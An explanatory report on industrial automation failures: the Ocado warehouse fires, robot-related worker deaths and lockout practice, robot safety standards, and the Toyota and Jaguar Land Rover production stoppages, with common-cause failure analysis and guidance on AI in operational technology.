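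In 1990 a fire broke out in the roof of an office building in Basingstoke, in the same county, and a fire officer had the sprinklers shut down before crews had located the fire. The building was a total loss. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's judgment in *Capital & Counties Plc v Hampshire County Council* (1997) records the trial judge's finding that sprinklers and firefighters together would have saved most of the building. The judge could not say whether sprinklers alone would have prevented its total loss.

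Judging by the recorded times, an unstaffed warehouse at Andover with a working alarm link would probably have fared better than the real one. A staffed warehouse would have fared better still if the engineer had called the fire service at 02:15 and everyone had left the sprinklers alone. The case for running the warehouse without staff is therefore weaker than the case for an automatic call that staff cannot delay.

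### Erith

London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that the brigade was called to the Erith fire at 12:42 on 16 July 2021 and that about 800 staff had left before crews arrived. About 100 firefighters fought the "very deep seated" fire and had it under control at 02:17 the next morning, and nobody was hurt.

Ocado first said the fire "appears to have been caused" by three robots colliding, according to Logistics Manager. Ten days later, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) stated this as fact. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade had at first called the cause unclear, so the collision account relies mainly on Ocado's own statements.

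Ocado has not explained why the robots collided. *Incident 126* in the AI Incident Database lists the fire as harm from an AI system, but a broken wheel or a lost radio signal could also cause a collision. Without a published investigation, there is no good reason to blame a learned model.

The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was partly working again within two days. Ocado credited measures to limit fires, many of which it had introduced after a safety review in 2019. After the Andover fire, it had removed the plastic lids, added smoke detectors close to the equipment and planned heat sensors for the room-temperature grids.

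These changes probably helped, but the two fires differed in other ways. Hundreds of people were at Erith when the fire started, and neither Ocado nor the fire brigade mentions anyone turning off the sprinklers. Comparing the fires therefore can't separate the effect of better detectors from that of leaving the sprinklers on.

Even a contained fire cost Ocado £35 million in sales, according to Grocery Gazette's *Ocado pledges to stop robots burning down warehouses* (2021). Its chief executive, Tim Steiner, blamed the old robot design for both fires and said that with the new robots "nothing would have happened". Steiner was selling the new robots, and only years of operation could support such a strong claim.

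### Response time and growth time

A general rule for any hazard that grows is

time to detect + time to alert + time to reach < time to grow beyond control

At Andover, detection took 34 minutes and alerting about 29. The fire engines then arrived within a few minutes, but "reach" has to mean getting water onto the fire. The firefighters never got water to its core, so the left-hand side had no upper limit.

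It is uncertain how long crews had before the fire was out of control. Hampshire's chief fire officer said that a small initial fire took a "dramatic turn" early on the second day. If the fire was still small until then, crews had most of a day to put it out, and the hour lost at the start mattered less than the layout. But it may already have been out of control deep in the grid while it looked contained from outside. The fire service leans towards this view, since it concluded that nothing its crews did after the delay and the sprinkler shutdown could have saved the building.

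The terms also depend on each other. At 01:41 the fire was on a robot at the edge of the grid, where a nozzle fixed above the charger or a person with an extinguisher might have dealt with it. An hour later it was in a place nobody could enter. Earlier detection would therefore also have shortened the time to reach the fire.

On an unattended site, the building's own systems have to respond to a fire first. Suppose a detector takes two minutes to notice a fire, an automatic call takes one, and a crew takes ten to arrive and fifteen more to get water onto the fire. The sprinklers then have to hold the fire for almost all of those 28 minutes. The operator should be able to show that they can, using a full-scale test with the same crates stacked in the same way. FM, the insurer that designed Andover's sprinklers, has tested systems that locate a fire quickly and send water to that spot, and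 chose open-topped crates as one of the hazards to study.

A warehouse fire can take days to put out even after it is under control. On 18 July 2026, a fire broke out on the sixth floor of a warehouse run by the online retailer Coupang in Incheon, South Korea. Lee (2026), in *Factory automation, lithium batteries present new fire safety challenges*, reports that hundreds of robots with lithium-ion batteries were on the floor below, and that firefighters prioritized keeping the flames away from them. They largely succeeded, but the fire took 61 hours to bring under control and 109 to put out.

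The robots don't appear to have started the fire at Coupang's Incheon warehouse. Investigators suspected a lithium battery in a stored item but could not confirm this, and police closed the case without finding a cause, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police close Coupang Incheon warehouse fire probe with cause unknown*. The main similarity to Andover is the difficulty of reaching the fire. Herald Business' *Why did the Coupang Inc warehouse fire burn for 110 hours?* describes crews spraying water from outside because they couldn't get in, and quotes a fire-safety professor who warned that goods on the shelves can block water from the sprinklers.

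### Who should be able to turn off the sprinklers

Toyota lets any worker stop the line, and this works because a needless stop usually wastes only production time. But turning off sprinklers leaves the building less protected from fire, so very few people should be able to do it, and only under strict conditions.

The Court of Appeal described a "golden rule" of firefighting that sprinklers should not normally be turned off until the fire is certainly and completely out. Warehouse staff broke this rule at Andover, and a professional fire officer broke it at Basingstoke, so rank alone is not enough of a safeguard. A better rule would let only the officer in charge order the shutdown, after a crew has found the fire and confirmed that it is out, with someone standing at the valve ready to reopen it.

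People also disable protection because they don't believe the alarm. In 2021 a fire at another Coupang warehouse, in Icheon, killed a firefighter. Control-room staff had reset the alarm six times without sending anyone to look, according to Lee's *All Six Alarms at Coupang Logistics Center Fire Turned Off*, and the sprinklers started about eight minutes late. An expert quoted in Asia Economy's *Did Someone Turn Off the Sprinkler* suggested that people had learned to ignore alarms because so many were false. Reducing false alarms, which also matters in chip plants, therefore helps keep sprinklers enabled.

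A sprinkler valve sometimes has to be closed, for example for maintenance or because a pipe has burst, and the danger then is that nobody reopens it. Park's *Coupang logistics center failed fire safety inspections three times before blaze* reports that inspectors found a closed sprinkler valve and a disabled alarm link at the Incheon building in 2023, before Coupang moved in. A valve that signals a monitoring centre whenever it is closed would expose this quickly. In a robotic warehouse, an interlock could also cut power to the chargers until the valve is open again. The software that runs the robots should not be able to close the valve, because it has no need to and a fault could then remove the fire protection as well.

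## Deaths and injuries of people who entered automated cells

Most robot cells have a door, unlike the storage grid at Ocado's Andover warehouse, which nobody could enter. In a plant that normally runs unattended, people enter the cells mainly to fix a fault, such as a jammed part or a dirty sensor. The machinery inside may be still only because it is waiting for a signal, and fixing the fault may trigger that signal and start the machinery.

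Three deaths show how this happens. The official accounts describe conventional robots, sensors and control programs, and none mentions AI playing a part.

### Alabama, Michigan and South Korea

On 18 June 2016 Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a cell at Ajin USA's car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, to deal with a sensor fault. Three co-workers went in too, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2023). One of the machines started up and a robotic arm struck Elsea, who died of her injuries.

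The missing safeguard was lockout, which means cutting off a machine's energy and padlocking the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. Ajin had a written lockout procedure, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* says the company knew for at least two years that its supervisors weren't enforcing it effectively. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells at least five times in front of supervisors without locking out, and supervisors did so themselves two other times.

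Those numbers also suggest why the rule had lapsed. If a lockout took five minutes, the five needed in that quarter of an hour would have stopped the machinery for another 25 minutes. This doesn't excuse Ajin, but besides stricter supervisors, a line with so many faults needs fewer faults or a faster way to make a cell safe. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation and had to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. In 2023 a judge upheld most of the safety citations against it, with more than $1.3 million in penalties.

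Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015 at Ventra Ionia in Michigan, which made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Retractable walls divided her assembly line into six zones. To enter a zone, a technician pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose to keep out the robots on either side, while the other zones kept running. The technician then had to put a lock on the door to keep it from closing.

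The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021) sets out the likely sequence of events. A robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall to take a welded hitch from zone 140. The hitch was crooked, and the robot stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook shut down zone 150 and went in to free the arm. The shutdown should have raised the wall, but the arm was in the way. She had to stand in zone 140 to free the arm, and she climbed over the wall instead of walking round to the other door.

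Zone 140 still had power because nobody had used its door, and the wall on its far side stayed down. Sensors there checked whether the fixtures were empty, but a full fixture could register as empty if its hitch shifted by four millimetres. That apparently happened after Holbrook moved the arm. A robot from zone 130 reached in with another hitch and crushed her head.

Within hours, engineers reprogrammed the line so that opening any of these doors shut down all three zones. The safety regulator fined the plant $7,000 for not using lockout, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers*. Prodomax, which built the line, argued that it could not have foreseen such a dangerous act. The judge disagreed, because Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls were there to stop people from crossing between zones. The lowered wall stood only 37 inches (94 cm)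 above a platform. Prodomax settled midway through the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Man Whose Wife Was Killed by Factory Robot Settles Mid-Trial* reports, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

People often cite the third death, in November 2023, as an example of AI going wrong. A man in his forties who worked for a robot installer was checking a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, when its arms pressed him against a conveyor belt. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) carried an early agency report that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers.

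Police rejected this within days. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations says the robot was not AI-powered and only moved boxes onto pallets. Another officer said that its sensors detected boxes, and that security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it. The robot was therefore able to move while he was within its reach. Police said the early evidence pointed to human error more than a faulty machine, but they were still investigating the robot's design. It is unclear which safeguard should have prevented it from moving.

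### How many people robots kill

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) provides the best US count. Layne searched the descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person.

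At least 24 of the 41 people (58.5%) died during maintenance. Of the 17 whose maintenance task was recorded, 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true numbers are probably higher, because the census had no code for robots and many descriptions were short. The share who died during maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but later descriptions were more detailed, so the rise may not be real.

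Seven to nine people died in each five-year period after 1997. Worldwide, annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017. American installations may have grown more slowly, but the risk per robot very probably still fell.

More recent American figures are rougher. *Accident Search Results*, from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, lists 20 accidents under the keyword "robot" from January 2019 to February 2024. Nine were fatal, including one death from natural causes. The other eight average about 1.6 a year, the same as Layne's figure, although a robot may not have caused every death.

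Non-fatal accidents are far more common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, with 27 to 49 each year.

### How a cell should protect the person inside

The outermost protection is a fence with an interlocked gate, which stops the robot when someone opens it. Where parts have to pass in and out, a light curtain can replace part of the fence, using a row of light beams that stops the robot when something breaks them. The curtain has to be far enough from the danger for the robot to stop before a person gets there. Safety engineers usually assume that people approach at 1.6 metres a second, so if the whole system takes half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm.

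People sometimes bypass safety guards. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker who jumped a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. Ronald Adams, a mechanic, died in April 2025 when a robot arm pinned him at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan. According to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, his family's lawsuit alleges that someone had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism electronically. The machine's supplier blames Stellantis' working procedures, and the Adams family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself.

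When a guard or an emergency button stops a machine, what happens to the power matters. Engineers distinguish three categories of stop.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once and relies on brakes or friction | Yes |
| 1 | Uses the motors to slow down under control, then cuts their power | Yes |
| 2 | Uses the motors to slow down and keeps them powered | No |

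A category 1 stop is often better for a fast robot with a heavy load, because the robot can drop the load or swing off its path if it loses power abruptly. A category 2 stop lets work resume quickly, but a robot holding still under power looks much like one that is switched off.

An emergency stop does not replace lockout, because a colleague can release the button and restart the machine.

1. Tell the people affected and stop the machine normally.
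2. Disconnect every source of energy, including compressed air and hydraulic pressure.
3. Each person who will go in puts their own padlock on the disconnected switches and valves and keeps the key.
4. Release or block any stored energy, such as a raised arm or pressure left in a cylinder.
5. Try to start the machine, to check that it is dead.

Afterwards each person removes their own lock, and the machine can't start until the last one is off, so nobody has to remember who is inside.

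In September 2026, two workers entered the cell of a pallet-loading robot at the Ottogi SF food factory, also in Goseong. One came out, thought the other had left too, and pressed the reset button, according to the company disclosure in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026). The robot crushed the man who was still inside, and he died four days later. The labour ministry found that nobody had locked out the robot and that the victim usually drove a forklift, the South Korean broadcaster KNN (2026) reported. If the victim had put his own padlock on the power switch, pressing the reset button would not have started the robot.

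The robot has to move while someone is close to it during some jobs, such as teaching it a new position. For these, the worker switches it to a manual mode, which normally limits its speed to 250 millimetres a second, and carries an enabling switch. The robot moves only while the worker holds this switch in its middle position. A frightened person may let go or squeeze hard, so either action stops the robot.

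The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death that occurred without this protection. In March 2018, a 63-year-old American worker adjusted a sensor, left the cell and asked the operator to restart it. He watched the robots complete two cycles without trouble and stepped in during the third, when an arm came down on his head. An enabling switch also has limits because it normally controls only one robot or cell. Holbrook needed the control pendant for zone 150's robot, but the robot that killed her came from zone 130.

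Closing the gate must not be enough to restart the machine, because the person who closed it may be inside the cell. Restarting should take a separate, deliberate act. In 2019 a worker went into a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door, and the robotic arm struck him and ruptured his intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. The reset button should therefore be outside the cell, where nobody inside can reach it and the person pressing it can see the whole danger area.

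The crew also needs an agreed signal before anyone starts the machine. In February 2026 the Habikino Labour Standards Inspection Office in Japan referred an ice-making company to prosecutors on suspicion of having no such signal. A machine that moves ice had started while three workers were cleaning it and replacing parts, and all three were injured.

### ISO 10218:2025, mobile robots and humanoids

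ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the finished cell, including its guards. The 2025 edition, the first major revision since 2011, specifies more explicitly which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable each must be. It also sets lighter requirements for small, slow robots that can exert little force.

The revision adds the rules for robots that share a space with people, which used to be in a separate document. It treats "collaborative" as a property of the application, not the robot. An arm that moves gently is still unsafe to work beside if it is holding a sharp blade. The revision also requires manufacturers to consider cyberattacks that could affect safety. None of these changes is specifically about learned control. The standard also won't do much soon for people working on older lines, because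 companies keep robots for a decade or more.

Mobile robots can't be fenced off, so they depend mainly on scanners that slow or stop them when someone is near. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and the American standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including those that carry an arm. Seven of the 41 deaths in Layne's study involved mobile robots. Maintenance is still dangerous, because a scanner aimed at the path ahead doesn't protect someone under a forklift's raised forks. In December 2015 the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a worker at a water-bottling company, according to the US government's *Fatality Narrative*. Layne describes what appears to be the same case, in which the victim was removing debris from the vehicle when it reactivated.

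Humanoids are even harder to make safe, because a robot that balances on two legs falls over when its power is cut. Its safe state might be a controlled crouch, which needs working motors and software. The International Organization for Standardization began work in 2025 on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively, but such projects usually take about three years. Companies now starting trials in car plants therefore have to rely on general machinery rules and their own risk assessments. Keeping people out of the humanoid's area is the simplest solution, but it removes much of the reason for buying one.

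### What AI changes

Workers can't rely on predicting a robot's movements to stay safe. A robot that follows a fixed program repeats its movements, so workers learn to expect them. The technician who died in 2018 had watched two cycles and probably thought he knew what came next. The robot that killed Holbrook was following its program, but a false sensor reading made it move unexpectedly. Prediction is even less reliable when a robot has a learned controller, because it may take a different path each time. Locking out a robot keeps it still with either type of controller.

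Remote restart is a more serious change. An on-call technician who restarts a machining cell from home may not see someone crouching behind a fixture, out of camera view. The worker at Ottogi SF made this mistake even though he had been in the cell himself. An AI agent that clears faults and restarts machines may also miss someone in the cell, and it may restart machines dozens of times a night.

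Remote restart can be reasonably safe if nobody has entered the cell since it last ran. An interlock could enforce this by blocking remote commands from the moment someone opens the gate until a person at the cell has checked it and pressed reset. This would not have saved Holbrook, who entered zone 140 without using its door. To detect people who enter that way, the cell also needs sensors that cover the floor inside it.

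An AI vision model could help by detecting people anywhere in the cell. Suppose workers enter a plant's cells 2,000 times a year and the model misses one person in 1,000. If cameras replaced lockout, nothing would prevent a restart during two entries a year. If workers also used lockout but forgot it on 1% of entries, they would rely on the cameras alone 20 times a year, and both protections would fail together about once in 50 years.

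That calculation assumes the two failures are independent. If workers trusted the cameras and stopped locking out on half of their entries, both would fail together about once a year. The model's misses could also cluster in the worst places, such as under a conveyor. Layne notes that sensors and AI still need to get better at distinguishing objects of the same colour and working in low light, which is a problem on a floor that is dark to save electricity. The sensible use of such a model is to stop a machine or block a restart, never to certify that a cell is empty. European law has special approval rules for some safety components that use machine learning.

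### Do fewer people mean fewer injuries?

The safety case for unattended production is fairly strong. People who aren't on the floor can't strain their backs, breathe fumes or step in front of a forklift, and these ordinary hazards hurt far more people than robots do. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015), written for the robot industry's association, found 27 deaths in robot-related accidents in OSHA's reports from 1984 to 2013. Work accidents of all kinds killed 4,585 Americans in 2013 alone. Economists studying Germany have linked greater exposure to robots with physically lighter work and about 5% less disability.

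Removing production workers would not eliminate robot accidents, because people would still do maintenance work. Employing only maintenance staff in American factories would have prevented at most 17 of the 41 deaths Layne found.

Fewer entries would reduce the rest, and better self-correction would make entries less frequent. Suppose workers enter a line's cells 40 times a week, and improved software clears 95% of the faults that bring them in, leaving two entries a week. The total risk would still fall unless each remaining entry became at least 20 times as dangerous as before.

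The remaining entries are probably more dangerous, though 20 times more dangerous seems unlikely. They involve faults the software couldn't clear, and the people who deal with them get less practice. A thinly staffed plant may also send in whoever is available, as Ottogi SF apparently did with its forklift driver.

The person may also be alone. A machine killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, and he lay undiscovered for half an hour, according to Hackaday. In 2023 an automated feed hopper trapped a worker who was alone in a Canadian egg barn. WorkSafeBC's *Worker died when caught between hen colony and feed hopper* found that he couldn't free himself and died of his injuries. A colleague who knew how to stop the machine might have done so in time. Urada's co-workers were there when the robot trapped him, but they didn't know how to turn it off.

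An unattended plant can avoid most of this danger by leaving a failed cell stopped until two trained people are on site. The machining cell whose drill breaks at two in the morning would then lose about four hours of production. The owner should accept this loss as part of running overnight, or whoever is on call will be under pressure to go in alone.

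## Computer failures that stopped production at Toyota and Jaguar Land Rover

A car plant with working robots and a full shift of workers still can't build cars if its computers can't order parts. This problem stopped Toyota's Japanese plants for a day in August 2023. Two years later, a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) for five weeks. Neither company was running lights-out, since thousands of people work in these plants, but both relied on software to keep material flowing, as a self-orchestrating supply chain does. That software was conventional, and none of the published accounts mentions AI playing a part in either stoppage.

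### A full disk at Toyota

Toyota traced its failure to routine maintenance on 27 August 2023. Staff were deleting and reorganising old data in the database behind the parts-ordering system when the disk ran out of space, and several of the servers that process orders stopped. A big clean-up can temporarily need more disk space than it frees, because many databases record each deletion before they free any space, or build a new copy of a table before discarding the old one. Toyota hasn't said whether this was the reason.

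Backup servers should then have taken over, but they ran on the same system as the main servers and failed in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *Toyota Shut Down 14 Factories Due to 'Insufficient Disk Space'* reports that Toyota had to stop 28 assembly lines at 14 plants. On 29 August engineers moved the data to a server with more capacity, and the plants restarted the next day. TechSpot's *Toyota's "insufficient disk space" blunder brings car manufacturing plants to a halt* puts the lost output at about 13,000 cars.

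A simple interlock might have prevented the failure by comparing the free space with what the clean-up needed and blocking the clean-up if there was too little. Toyota could also have cleaned up one set of servers and waited a day before touching the other. The company says it reproduced the failure when it put its countermeasures in place, which is good evidence that it fixed this fault but much weaker evidence about any other fault the main and backup servers might share.

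### Why the plants stopped within a day

Toyota is famous for just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before the line needs them. This saves storage space and money, and exposes defects quickly. A bad batch of brackets can sit in a warehouse for weeks before anyone notices, but if the plant holds only a few hours' stock, the first bad bracket reaches the line the same day.

The disadvantage is that the plant can't run for long without new deliveries. If 13,000 cars a day are spread evenly, each plant builds about 930, so one day's stock of seats would be 930 sets, in the right colours and trims for the next day's cars. A plant can run only until its first part runs out, so one with two days' worth of bolts and four hours' worth of seats can run for four hours.

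The 14 plants couldn't cover for one another because they all depended on the same ordering system. In March 2022, a cyberattack on Kojima Industries, a supplier of plastic parts, also led Toyota to stop all 14 plants for a day.

### What a shared cause does to a backup

The failure of both sets of Toyota's servers is a clear example of common-cause failure. If two servers each have a probability *p* = 0.001 of failing in any month, and they fail independently, both fail in the same month with probability *p*², or on average once in a million months.

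Now suppose that a tenth of each server's failures come from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this fraction beta (β), and the chance that both servers fail becomes

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

or about once in 10,000 months. The shared cause has made a double failure about a hundred times more likely, even though each server is as reliable as before.

Ten thousand months is 833 years for each pair, so a company with 100 such pairs would have a double failure about every eight years. If the failures within each pair were independent, the company would have one every 833 years.

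Buying a third identical server would hardly help, because a cause that disables two will probably disable the third. Halving β would halve the rate of double failures. It is therefore usually better to make the backup more different from the original, for instance by giving it separate storage and a different maintenance day, than to add copies.

β is hard to measure from experience. The company with 100 pairs would see two or three single failures a year but only one double failure in eight years, so it would need decades of records for a decent estimate. Engineers often estimate β from a checklist of how separate the components are instead. An average β can also hide a cause that is certain to affect both components. If Toyota's backup had the same data and the same disk limit, whatever filled one disk was bound to fill the other.

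### Five weeks at Jaguar Land Rover

JLR's problems began before its plants stopped. In *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit*, Goldman, Bradley and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the attack from interviews with people familiar with the investigation. The later dates come from the government, the company and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the cost of cyber incidents.

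| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | A hacker's post shows that someone is inside JLR's network. JLR updates software and rebuilds an ageing server used in manufacturing, but other attackers are already inside |
| 31 August | The attack begins, and JLR shuts down its systems within hours |
| 1 September | Production stops |
| 23 September | JLR extends the stoppage to 1 October |
| 25 September | Invoicing, spare-parts logistics and a finance system are coming back |
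| 28 September | The government announces a loan guarantee |
| 8 October | JLR announces a return to limited production |
| Mid-November | Output returns to normal |

The attackers used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files by encrypting them. Goldman and colleagues report that investigators blame a Russian group and are still examining whether the Russian state was involved. A different group had claimed responsibility, and no one demanded money.

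The ransomware's designers meant it to encrypt both the primary and the backup servers. Attackers are an especially bad common cause of failure because they deliberately look for the backups, and a value of β based on accidental failures can't account for that.

JLR stopped its own factories. Its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2 September 2025) describes "proactively shutting down our systems" to limit the damage. According to Goldman and colleagues, this kept the attackers from taking complete control of the company's global network. The shutdown was a company-wide human override and probably the right decision, although it halted plants in five countries.

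It is unclear whether the attack reached the equipment that runs the production lines. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) thinks JLR's decision to shut down suggests a significant risk that the attack had reached this equipment or would do so. But it also considers major damage to the equipment unlikely, because production restarted in early October. If that is right, most of JLR's machines were in working order, as Toyota's were.

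### Suppliers and the loan guarantee

The stoppage hurt suppliers because JLR stopped ordering parts and had trouble paying for the ones it had already received. JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers, which have thousands of suppliers of their own. The Cyber Monitoring Centre reports that suppliers cut pay and laid off staff, and that at least one took out a personally backed loan to keep going. These difficulties explain why JLR restored invoicing before car production. On 25 September JLR said it had increased its capacity to process invoices and was clearing the backlog of payments.

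The government responded by guaranteeing a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion, repayable over five years. The UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee* describes the aim as strengthening JLR's cash reserves so that it could support a supply chain employing about 120,000 people. Such guarantees typically cover up to 80% of the lender's risk. Mahajan (2025) reports in *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover* that the business secretary had to order the export credit agency to provide this guarantee because it fell outside the agency's normal criteria.

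JLR (2026) still listed the loan as undrawn on 30 June 2026, nine months after the government's announcement, so none of it had reached a supplier by then. The guarantee may have helped anyway, since a company with £1.5 billion in reserve can spend its other cash more freely. JLR had arranged a separate £2 billion credit facility six days before the announcement, according to JLR (2025).

SC Media UK's *UK watchdog raises concerns over Jaguar Land Rover's cyber bailout* reports that Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, called the guarantee "an unfortunate precedent" because the government had no clear criteria for it. The objection is fair, because large manufacturers that expect a rescue have less reason to pay for backups and spare stock, and a small supplier with the same problem can't expect one.

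### How the £1.9 billion estimate works

The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated in October 2025 that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover would cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affect more than 5,000 organisations. The Centre modelled the cost rather than adding it up from companies' accounts.

The model starts with JLR's British plants, which normally make about 5,000 cars a week. It estimates that each week without production costs JLR £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs, such as rent, that continue when production stops. It assumes a five-week stoppage, then a steady recovery from 8 October to early January, and applies the same production pattern to suppliers. It also includes losses to dealers and local businesses and JLR's recovery costs, but leaves out losses abroad.

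A steady recovery loses half as much output as a full stop of the same length. In the centre's model, the recovery lasts long enough to lose more output than the stoppage, so the result depends heavily on when the recovery ends.

| | Recovery by early January (the centre's assumption) | Recovery by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Full stoppage | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Length of recovery | about 12.5 weeks | about 5.5 weeks |
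| Output lost during recovery | 6.25 weeks' worth | 2.75 weeks' worth |
| Total output lost | 11.25 weeks' worth | 7.75 weeks' worth |
| JLR's loss at £108 million a week | £1.2 billion | £0.8 billion |

The centre also assumed that JLR would make up some output by running at 120% of normal for three months, which would reduce both totals.

JLR's managers later said output was back to normal by mid-November, according to Eastern Eye's *Jaguar Land Rover production plunges 43 per cent following devastating cyber attack*. If they were right, the centre's estimate for lost production was about 45% too high, for suppliers as well as JLR. Lost production makes up the vast majority of the £1.9 billion, so correcting it would cut the estimated cost to the UK to roughly £1.3–1.4 billion. The attack would still be among the most expensive the country has had.

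JLR recorded £196 million of costs from the incident in the quarter to September 2025 and another £64 million in the following quarter (JLR, 2026), for a total of £260 million. This total doesn't include the profit JLR lost on cars it didn't build.

### Triton and the case for separation

The Toyota and JLR failures cost money but put nobody in danger. In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with software that researchers later named Triton. The attack accidentally caused a fault in the system's controllers, which put the plant into its safe state. Without the fault, the attackers might have disabled the safety system unnoticed and then used the ordinary controls to create a dangerous condition.

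Suppose a plant's ordinary controls let the pressure in a vessel rise dangerously once every 10 years, and the safety system fails to respond to one in 1,000 such events. If the two failures are independent, the vessel bursts about once in 10,000 years. That estimate doesn't apply if an intruder controls both systems, because the intruder can burst the vessel at will.

Control and safety systems should therefore have separate controllers, sensors and networks, with no connection between them that can carry commands. A one-way link can still send the safety system's readings to engineers without letting anything back in. Many safety controllers also have a physical key switch that blocks changes to the program unless someone at the cabinet turns it. In a factory with no staff on site, it is tempting to leave the key in the position that allows remote changes, so that nobody has to drive in.

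### What the standard and the guidance ask for

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Under these standards, the owner should divide the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control every connection between them, so that an intruder in the office network can't move freely to the machines. Safety equipment should be in its own zone or clearly separated from other equipment.

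The series grades protection from 1 to 4, like safety integrity levels, but the grades are based on the type of attacker rather than a failure rate. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with large resources. At the upper levels, the control system must be able to cut all outside connections ("island mode"). The series also requires backups and a way to restore the system to a known secure state.

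*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with partners from six other countries. Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether the plant needs it, to govern and test it, and to build in oversight and failsafes.

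CISA and its partners advise owners to check first whether an established method would do the job. Owners should test AI systems away from live production, limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual operation. The plant should send data to the AI without giving it standing access to plant systems. CISA and its partners also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

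Neither document was written for a stoppage like Toyota's, and the guidance came out after both, but it is still worth asking what their measures would have done.

| Measure | Toyota, 2023 | JLR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate zones for offices and plant | No help, because nobody broke in | Might have let lines stay on, until they ran out of parts or orders |
| Backup without a shared cause | Would probably have prevented the stoppage | Would have sped up the rebuild, but JLR still had to remove the attackers |
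| Trial away from the live system | Would probably have exposed the disk limit | Little help |
| Simpler or manual ordering | Might have kept some lines running | Might have kept some lines running, if the plant's own systems were clean |

Separation protects a plant's machines from an intruder, but the plant still needs deliveries of parts. A JLR plant in island mode could have run until it used up its stock of parts, and would then have stopped as Toyota's did.

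Both documents also focus too narrowly on the systems that run equipment. Toyota's failure began in its ordering system, which is a business system, and CISA expects language models to be used mainly at the business levels. An AI agent that orders parts could therefore stop a factory without touching a machine controller, and it could destabilise orders even when all its servers work. Companies should apply the same tests and fallbacks to ordering software if a plant can't run for a day without it.

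CISA also expects AI-enabled attacks on office and plant systems to increase as companies deploy more AI. Faster attacks would leave less time for a decision like JLR's, which took hours. Software could disconnect the plant automatically, but false alarms would be expensive. A stoppage costs JLR's British plants £108 million a week, or about £22 million per working day. Island mode makes a false alarm much cheaper, because the lines can keep running while someone checks the alarm.

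### Manual ordering and spare stock

When an ordering system fails, people can't do its work by telephone, because each plant builds 930 cars a day from thousands of different parts. Those who once placed orders by hand may also have retired, and the skill fades, as it may have among the operators of the ENEOS column.

A more practical fallback is an agreed delivery plan. Every evening, the ordering system could send each supplier a fixed delivery list for the next two days, which the supplier would follow if no new orders arrived. Some parts would be wrong, because customers change their options and machines scrap parts, but most cars could still be built. Toyota tries to keep its daily production even, so a plan made yesterday is often fairly accurate for tomorrow. The company would have to practise this with its suppliers and keep a copy of the list where a full disk or an intruder could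 not affect it.

Spare stock is simpler but costs money all the time. Suppose the parts for one JLR car cost £40,000 and holding stock costs 10% of its value a year. One day's stock for the British plants, enough for 1,000 cars, would be worth £40 million and cost £4 million a year to hold. The stock would pay for itself if it prevented a one-day stoppage, which would cost £22 million, at least once every five and a half years.

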